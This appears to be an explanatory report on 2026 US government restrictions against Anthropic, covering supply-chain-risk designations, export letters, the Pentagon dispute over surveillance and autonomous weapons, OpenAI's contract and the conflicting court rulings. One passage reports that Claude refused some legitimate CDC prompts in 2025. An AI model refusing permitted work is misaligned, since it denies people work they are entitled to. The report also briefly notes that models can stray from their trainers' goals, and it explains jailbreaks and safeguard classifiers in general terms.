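# Government restrictions on a single frontier AI developer, and whether they can be judged apart from its safety claims

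## What can a government do to restrict one AI developer?

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They sell general-purpose models, which can be used for tasks as different as drafting contracts and finding security holes in a computer network. Governments buy these models and also worry about them. Most laws that bind these companies apply to all of them, but a single-developer restriction is a government measure against one named AI company or its models. The United States imposed two on Anthropic in 2026. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to deny foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

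### Three kinds of safety claim

Officials usually defend such measures on safety grounds, and the developer usually answers in the same terms. Both are then making safety claims, which are statements about how dangerous a model or a use of it is, or how well its developer has protected it. People use the word "safety" for three rather different claims, and each needs different evidence.

The simplest safety claim is that a model is dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 50 partners access to a model called Mythos Preview, citing its strong ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government and Anthropic*, 2026). Outsiders can check such a claim fairly directly by giving the model the task and seeing whether it succeeds.

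A developer may also claim that its safeguards work, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5 to the public as a powerful model "made safe for general use". Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, including training it to refuse and automatic filters called classifiers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past them. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of blocked tasks, while a narrow one unlocks only a few. One successful jailbreak refutes a claim of perfect protection, but no number of failed attempts can prove it. Perfection is also a poor standard, since the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that safeguards were improving but that it had still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. A jailbreak alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's maker is worse than its rivals. Judging that requires knowing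 what the jailbreak unlocks and how much skill and time it takes.

The last kind of claim is that nobody should use a model for a certain purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights. Reliability tests can provide evidence about the first claim, but the second is a moral and legal position that no test could settle.

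The US government can check the technical claims itself through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that CAISI evaluates models before release under agreements with the major labs and has examined what they can do with their safeguards removed. He adds that the government has published no standard linking a given test result to a given restriction.

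### The instruments

The table compares the main instruments. Its rows on data protection and online safety describe the European Union and Britain; the others describe the United States.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who decides | Notice to the company | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a contract | The government's convenience; no fault needed | The agency's contracting officer | Written notice of termination | A board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, mostly over money |
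| Pentagon supply-chain-risk designation | Risk that an adversary subverts a national security system | Secretary of Defense, Army, Navy or Air Force | None required beforehand | Federal courts, but no bid protest if the Pentagon withholds its reasons |
| FASCSA designation | Risk that any person subverts, or extracts data from, information technology | Head of any executive agency | 30 days to reply, which an agency can postpone in an emergency | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
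| "Is informed" export letter | Unacceptable risk of a forbidden end use, such as foreign military intelligence | Commerce Department | The letter itself | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| Consumer-protection demand | Suspected unfair or deceptive practices | Federal Trade Commission | The demand, with a deadline | The Commission, then a federal district court |
| Data-protection order | Breach of data-protection law | National data-protection authority | Normally a chance to comment; less in urgent cases | National courts |
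| Online-safety order | Breach of online-safety duties | Ofcom; a court, if the order blocks access | Provisional notice and time to respond | A specialist tribunal |
| Informal request | None | Any official | A call or a meeting | Nobody, unless the company can prove coercion |

Ending a contract is the mildest of these restrictions, because the government does little more than use a customer's right to stop buying. Federal contracts normally let the government terminate for its own convenience, and the supplier is mostly entitled to payment for work done and for the cost of stopping. Officials don't have to make any claim about safety. The loss may be small for a large lab. The Congressional Research Service compares a Pentagon award of up to $200 million with Anthropic's annualised revenue, which the company put above $47 billion in May 2026.

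A supply-chain-risk designation goes further because it can also keep a company out of other companies' government subcontracts. It is a finding that a supplier's products could endanger government systems, and it excludes them from covered government work. The official who makes it can exclude the supplier from a purchase and direct a contractor to exclude it from subcontracts. Two US statutes grant this power. One of them, section 3252 of title 10, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, gives it to the Pentagon for national security systems. The Secretary must determine in writing that the step is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and must explain both findings to congressional committees. The Secretary does not have to warn the company or hear from it first. Until December 2024, the Secretary also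 needed a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. Congress replaced that requirement with a duty to consult "procurement or other relevant officials", which removed most of the internal obstacles to a designation.

The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA. Every executive agency can use it, and it covers information technology, including cloud computing. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that an exclusion under FASCSA could extend to all federal contracts. FASCSA also concerns what "any person" may do to a system, whereas the Pentagon's statute concerns what "an adversary" may do, so an agency relying on FASCSA does not have to claim that the supplier, or anyone behind it, is an adversary.

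Congress balanced that breadth by giving the company a chance to respond. The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* sets out the steps. Two senior agency officials first make a joint recommendation to act. The agency then notifies the company, which has 30 days to submit information and argument against the recommendation. The agency head can decide only after that, applying the same two tests of whether the action is necessary and whether less intrusive measures are available. If the agency head finds an urgent national security interest, however, the agency can decide and act first, but must then give notice and consider the company's reply as soon as practicable. The agency head must also review each determination every year.

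A company that wants to contest a FASCSA action has 60 days to petition the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, and no other court can hear the claim. Under the U.S. Code's *Public Contracts*, the government gives classified evidence only to the judges, so the company may lose because of evidence it never sees.

The government can also restrict a single developer through export licensing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a list of items that exporters may not send to certain places without a licence. BIS can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for a named item or activity even if the list does not. According to the law firm Venable's *BIS Issues Guidance* (2024), the letter specifies its scope and how strictly BIS will judge applications, and a company that goes ahead without a licence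 breaks the export rules. Section 744.22, in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, is one rule that grants this power. It applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of listed countries, including China and Russia, and BIS reviews applications under it with a presumption of denial. Under a parallel rule, the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, an official can give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days.

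Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that such a letter does not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own technical analysis of the Anthropic models, he pointed to CAISI. Court review is also limited. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* exempts export-control functions from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which companies normally challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, but it cannot make the usual claim that a decision was arbitrary.

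Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export," so a letter about a model can bar a lab's own foreign engineers from using it. Whether remote use of a model is an export at all is open to dispute. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. It also cites a bill in Congress that would give BIS the power to control remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

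Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive practices, which could include a developer overselling its safeguards to the public. In these cases, FTC staff must use a civil investigative demand rather than a subpoena, according to ANA (2025), an advertisers' trade body. The demand can require written answers, documents and testimony. It doesn't take any product off the market, but responding takes lawyers' time and exposes the company to scrutiny. The FTC can then seek injunctions, restitution and, in some cases, civil penalties.

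Regulators elsewhere can act on the service itself. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a national authority can limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, which for a chatbot may amount to closing it in that country. If the authority sees an urgent need, it can impose a provisional measure for up to three months. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine a service that breaches the Online Safety Act and, in serious cases, ask a court to block access to it. Neither regulator needs a national security justification, but each has to identify a legal duty that the company broke or is likely to break.

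Informal requests leave the least record. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites US developers to show the government certain models up to 30 days before release, and expressly creates no licensing requirement. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *License to Model* (2026), doubts that the arrangement is voluntary in practice, because a lab that declines risks sudden export controls. Kessler's testimony, as reported by S&P Global, supports this view. He said developers now know that the bureau can restrict a model's spread if they stay outside the order's process. A lab that delays a release after an informal request has no formal decision to appeal.

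### One company or a general rule

A government that wants to control a risky capability could instead write a rule for every model that has it. The main argument for acting against one company is speed. Public rulemaking, with a draft and a comment period, commonly takes months, while a letter binds its recipient at once. Officials can also tailor the measure to a particular flaw and lift it once the company has fixed the flaw, without burdening anyone else. They can also use a letter to impose limits until a broader rule is ready. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) recounts that BIS wrote to chip companies in 2022 shortly before it published broad limits on chip exports to China.

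The same features make abuse easier. An official who wanted to punish one company through a general rule would also have to restrict its competitors, who would object. A private letter to one company avoids those objections, and outsiders cannot check its reasons against the facts. Treatment can be uneven even without ill will. The lawyer quoted by Export Compliance Daily complained in 2023 that the letters covered items that were not on the control list and did not treat everyone equally.

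Other developers learn little from such a letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) warns that one-off private directives leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat. The most important omission, which Hoefer identifies, is whether officials would restrict a model only when it adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or restrict any model with a sensitive capability, however common. The second approach could cover nearly every frontier model. In a letter of 18 June 2026, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked the Commerce Secretary whether the capability of concern was unique to one developer and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. Kessler told the House committee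 in July that he expects the government to develop more rules on the release of frontier models. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could adopt a published technical threshold, which would let other labs work out whether their models would be restricted.

### Three questions about any restriction

People arguing over these measures tend to treat three questions as one: whether the safety claim is true, why the government acted, and whether the measure was justified.

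Technical evidence is needed to judge whether a safety claim is true, at least when the claim is about a model's abilities or safeguards. Judging the government's motive requires other evidence, such as what officials wrote and said, when they acted, and how they treated a comparator, meaning another developer in a similar position. The two bad motives that matter most in law are retaliation, which is government punishment of a person or company for protected speech, and pretext, which is a stated reason for a decision that is not the real one. Whether a restriction is justified depends on proportionality, the requirement that it serve a legitimate aim, help achieve that aim, go no further than needed and do more good than harm.

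An official's motive, the existence of a dangerous flaw, and the proportionality of the restriction are separate questions. An official with a grudge may be right about the flaw. An official may also act honestly but shut down a whole service when a small repair would have fixed the problem. FASCSA allows for all three questions, because the agency must first rule out less intrusive measures and a court can strike down an action that lacks substantial support in the record or violates a constitutional right. Section 744.22 requires only an unacceptable risk, so BIS need not consider a milder measure before it sends the letter.

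## What was the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon about?

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic grew out of a contract negotiation. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. By then the company and the administration had been quarrelling over AI policy for about a year.

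### From supplier to supply-chain risk

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Much of that use ran through Palantir, a data-analysis company whose Maven Smart System supplies armed forces with intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Maven relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to a Reuters report cited in ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic its own agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years. The Pentagon's security agency also cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

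Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon ruled out the two disputed uses throughout this period, and the Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk in the company until March 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge ruled for Anthropic, but the government did not dispute these facts.

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new generative AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The demand therefore applied to all AI suppliers, although only Anthropic was later punished.

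From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Both sides also made their case in public. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) cites only one anonymous source for the claim that senior defence officials were frustrated with Anthropic and welcomed a chance to fight it publicly, but the officials' later posts are consistent with that claim.

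Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

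President Trump responded on social media the next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth posted soon afterwards that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The ban would have covered even work unrelated to the military.

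The supporting paperwork came later. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon acted under both supply-chain statutes, its own and FASCSA. On 5 March its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

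The Pentagon took months to replace Claude. In mid-March its AI chief said it would take over a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic tools then used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). By 10 September about 90% of the work had moved, including everything on Maven, Michael told reporters. He also conceded that the Pentagon had made a mistake unrelated to Anthropic's terms by being "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

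The legal dispute continued after the removal. A California judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation in September. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

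### The political quarrel before it

Amodei had made enemies in the administration before anyone proposed the "all lawful uses" clause. During the 2024 election campaign he urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris and described Trump as a "feudal warlord". In 2025 he opposed Trump's repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. Anthropic then lobbied Congress against a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Amodei called the measure "far too blunt an instrument" in *The New York Times*. He also criticised Trump's approach to restricting chip exports; Anthropic wants strict limits on the chips that reach China.

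Semafor reported in May 2025 that officials had also complained about Anthropic's hiring of people from the Biden administration, including Elizabeth Kelly, former director of the government's AI Safety Institute, and Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser. That October, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

The charge of "woke AI" also dates from 2025. Trump signed an executive order that July to keep "woke AI" out of the federal government, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials close to Sacks had examined whether Claude qualified. In January 2026 Hegseth attacked "woke AI" while announcing that the military would use Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI. Semafor reported that he meant Anthropic.

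In one of these disagreements, Anthropic's usage policy conflicted with surveillance work at the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration enforcement agency, which had caused friction with the administration by September 2025. The Pentagon's complaint a few months later was therefore partly a continuation of an existing argument about who may decide how the government uses Claude.

Politics alone cannot explain the dispute, since the Pentagon signed its $200 million agreement with Anthropic in the same month as the "woke AI" order. Officials who disliked Anthropic's views were still willing to buy its model until the company refused a contract term. The February posts did, however, repeat language from the earlier quarrel.

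### Are current models reliable enough for autonomous weapons?

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's frontier models "are simply not reliable enough to power" them. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He called partly autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but said it had not accepted.

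His public statement contains no error rates or test results, but in his emails to Michael he said Anthropic based the limits on its training and testing of Claude and its knowledge of how the model fails. The court record supports him in more general terms. It is undisputed that language models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them and can repeat mistaken judgments from their training data. The risk rises when a model acts with little or no human supervision.

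A weapon with even a low error rate can kill many people by mistake. A system that identified 99% of objects correctly would still misidentify 100 out of every 10,000, and some of those might be ambulances or friendly troops. A person who checks each target might catch the error before anyone fires.

Michael's own memo gives some support to Anthropic's view. To justify the designation, he wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box". The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If so, his warning is a reason for caution about putting any company's model in charge of a weapon.

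None of this measures how a model would perform at a particular military task. A fair test would compare the model with the alternatives, which are tired or frightened soldiers and older automated systems. It would also have to account for speed, because a defence against incoming missiles may need to fire before a person can react. Anthropic's claim is plausible as a reason to wait, but the company has not publicly shown how often Claude fails at such tasks or said what result would persuade it to lift the limit. The claim was also about the models of early 2026, so newer models need new tests.

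The Pentagon answered that the limit was unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on 26 February that the military did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The Pentagon also has a policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon summarises the directive as requiring AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to pass rigorous testing in realistic conditions before deployment.

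If the Pentagon follows that policy, an unreliable model should fail the tests and never reach the battlefield. But the directive is the Pentagon's own, so its leaders can change it without asking Congress. Anthropic wanted a promise that would still hold if the directive changed.

### Does existing law already prevent mass surveillance?

Parnell wrote that the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance "is illegal". If he was right, Anthropic was asking for a promise that added nothing to the law.

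The answer depends on what counts as surveillance. Amodei wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a powerful model can combine millions of them into a full picture of a person's life, and can do this for a whole population at once. That used to require far more analysts than any agency had. Axios noted that existing surveillance law does not account for AI, and that the Pentagon can already collect information ranging from social media posts to concealed-carry permits. Two civil-liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), told the appeals court that Anthropic's advocacy for limits was important because the Pentagon collects data so broadly.

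Anthropic also had a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. If an analyst asked it to trace a suspected foreign agent through purchased location records, it might search the records of millions of Americans and follow leads the analyst never requested. Officials could reasonably call this foreign intelligence, while a privacy lawyer might call it mass surveillance. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the whole dispute might depend on how each side defined "surveillance" and "autonomous".

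Anthropic had the stronger argument on this point. Some of what most people would call mass surveillance appears to be legal, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it. It is less clear whether a supplier should be the one to prohibit such surveillance, because Congress could do so for every agency and every model, whereas Anthropic's contract would bind only the Pentagon's use of Claude.

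### Would the limits have given Anthropic a veto?

Officials objected most strongly to the idea of a company deciding what the military may do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Michael wrote in his memo that the company had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

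Anthropic offered the call as a way to make its limits more flexible. But a commander could see it as having to phone a company in San Francisco in the middle of an operation and hope that someone there says yes. The Pentagon had a serious practical complaint here, because a supplier that reserves the right to judge urgent exceptions gains some say over operations, even if it rarely uses that right.

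However, Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the limits. The Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. If the Pentagon broke the terms, Anthropic would have the same remedies as any contractor, such as ending the agreement. Amodei also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier and offered to help with the move.

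The D.C. Circuit majority that ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) was less reassured. It pointed out that Anthropic also trains restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. In the best-documented case, in 2025, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix the problem. The Pentagon was using a special version called Claude Gov, so the incident is fair evidence that Claude can refuse legitimate government work, but weaker evidence about the military's model.

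The majority also cited a dispute over an overseas military operation. Michael said an Anthropic executive, while talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's role in it. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, the ethics or the model's ability to do the job. Before the blacklisting, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Anthropic's limits also permitted many military uses of Claude. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The limits also allowed Claude to be used in targeting as long as a human made the decision. In June 2026, Bloomberg asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International described as an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people, including 120 children. He said he did not know whether the military had used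 Claude in connection with the strike, but that such a use would not have broken Anthropic's limits.

Most of the outside groups that filed briefs in the Washington case supported Anthropic. They included retired senior officers, 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. The government's only supporter was Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. After the August ruling, he argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good argument for changing suppliers, and Anthropic did not dispute the Pentagon's right to do so.

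### What did OpenAI agree to?

Within hours of the posts on 27 February, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It published parts of the contract the next day and amended the surveillance terms on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI nevertheless accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused.

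| Subject | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI's published terms provide |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, with two fixed exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where legal | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | None until models are reliable and proper oversight exists | Model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
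| Technical checks | None on how the Pentagon used a deployed model | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own classifiers and cleared staff |

OpenAI's contract has weaker wording on autonomous weapons than Anthropic's because it stops the model from controlling them on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence on testing cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but the sentence on human control refers to policy without giving a date. Within days, *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examined whether such wording can prevent later rule changes from affecting the contract.

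OpenAI relies more on where its model runs. It supplies the model only through the cloud and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy on the device itself. The cloud-only restriction probably rules out use in a drone that has to work after losing its connection, but the argument is less convincing for a weapon that can take instructions over a network.

OpenAI's amended agreement came much closer to what Anthropic had wanted on surveillance. The first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities. The amendment prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data, the gap Amodei had described two days before the first version appeared. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services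 without a new agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for data about Americans that a search collects by accident. Even so, the Pentagon accepted a specific written limit on purchased data after insisting that the law was enough protection.

OpenAI also kept more technical control than Anthropic had. It retains "full discretion" over its safety systems and can update the classifiers that watch for forbidden uses. Claude Gov had only a limited monitor that could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see its results. Fear of a supplier's technical control therefore does not explain why the Pentagon preferred OpenAI. OpenAI's acceptance of the "all lawful purposes" principle and the administration's dislike of Anthropic are both possible explanations, but the contract language alone is not enough to tell which mattered more.

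Anthropic had also received compromise wording the night before Amodei's refusal. A spokesperson told Fortune that it came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will. Critics made a similar complaint about OpenAI's deal, and The Decoder wrote that "all lawful use" left plenty of leeway. Many users sided with Anthropic and pushed the Claude app to first place in Apple's App Store. Scientific American attributed OpenAI's surveillance amendment to public and internal pressure.

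Both chief executives soon expressed regret. OpenAI's Sam Altman admitted that he should not have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Amodei had told staff in an internal memo that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater" and that Anthropic was being punished for not offering Trump "dictator-like praise". He apologised for the memo after it leaked, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). OpenAI told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation, and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the terms OpenAI had accepted.

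## How did two courts reach opposite conclusions about the blacklisting?

Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in two courts on 9 March 2026. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled by two votes to one that the Pentagon had lawfully excluded a product that posed a security risk. The rulings differed partly because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes that define a supply-chain risk differently. The judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted, although they considered the same few weeks of events.

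### Why there were two cases

Hegseth's determination of 3 March invoked both the Pentagon's own statute, section 3252, and FASCSA. Only the D.C. Circuit may review a FASCSA exclusion, so Anthropic petitioned that court (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Section 3252 does not specify a court for challenges, and Anthropic challenged that designation in the trial court in San Francisco, its home city. Anthropic (2026) treated the two designations as separate in its brief to the appeals court.

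The California case covered Trump's order that every agency stop using Claude, Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and the section 3252 designation. The Washington case concerned only the FASCSA exclusion.

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending all three measures before her while the case went on, but she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by any lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend the FASCSA designation, so it stayed in force. The panel had not yet decided who was right and was weighing the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. It agreed to hear the case quickly.

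### How Lin found retaliation

The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people or companies for protected speech. In the western states covered by the Ninth Circuit appeals court, a company alleging retaliation must first prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in that response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin stressed that proving it could have done so is not enough.

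The government argued that Anthropic had only negotiated a contract and had not engaged in speech. Lin disagreed, citing *Janus*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court treated union bargaining over public employees' benefits as a matter of great public concern. She reasoned that Amodei had gone beyond negotiating one contract because he had argued in public about what limits the government should accept on its use of frontier AI. The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage others from speaking. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

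Lin's most direct evidence of motive was the risk memo that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote on 2 March. Michael described how Anthropic had grown from a manageable negotiating problem into an unacceptable threat. His reasons included the contract terms themselves, but also that the company had begun to act "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also complained that it had chosen to "publicly spat" with the Pentagon. The government's lawyers later argued that public hostility made sabotage more likely, but Lin found nothing in the record to support that claim.

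Lin drew similar conclusions from the posts of 27 February. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" a day after Amodei published his refusal. He and Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been polite throughout and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. Officials had also announced the punishment on social media before anyone had written the required findings. In her view, that made sense only if they wanted to make a public example of the company.

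The government replied that it would have designated Anthropic for refusing the clause even if the company had kept quiet. Lin rejected this for two main reasons. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a security clearance and praised its product, and no official had recorded any distrust until the dispute reached the newspapers. The government had also told her it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, accepting the clause would not have prevented the designation, and the refusal alone cannot explain why the Pentagon acted. This second argument is good but not conclusive, because the government might answer that a supplier that accepted the clause willingly would have less reason to tamper with a model.

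Michael kept negotiating after the designation, and both sides claimed this supported their case. The government said that officials who wanted to punish speech would have ended the talks. Lin thought the record showed two separate efforts, one to reach a deal in private and another to punish the company in public. She accepted that the Pentagon might well have signed a contract once it had made its point.

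In speech cases, courts are more lenient toward the government when it acts as an employer or a customer, and balance its practical needs against the speaker's rights. This test is named after *Pickering*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a teacher. Lin held that it did not apply, because a customer has no power to stop other companies from trading with a supplier. She added that Anthropic would have won under it anyway, because the government had shown no security need for such sweeping measures. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

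### Lin's other rulings

Anthropic also won on due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing before the government takes away certain interests. A company can't invoke this right over reputational damage alone. It must also have lost a legal right, and Lin found that Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work. She relied on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit itself had issued nine days earlier, in a case about Hesai, a Chinese technology company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Under that ruling, the government must disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company reply before it acts, unless it can show a particular need for urgency.

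Lin saw no such need here. Anthropic did not learn the factual basis for its designation until it sued, and it told the appeals court that it received one of the determinations only on 19 March. Lin thought an earlier exchange could have been useful because Michael's memo contained a basic mistake about how Anthropic delivers its models, which the company could easily have corrected.

Lin held that Anthropic's conduct was not a supply-chain risk under Section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She read this as a law about covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for an earlier version of the law described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary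 because it asks probing questions or "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but he sent identical letters to six committees that discussed no such measures. Congress had dropped from the statute a requirement for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but a Pentagon regulation still required one. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the assessment instead of the under secretary.

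Lin concluded from these failures and the timing that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. Michael had produced the risk memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the blacklisting. During the lawsuit, the government had also changed its account of the danger. It conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

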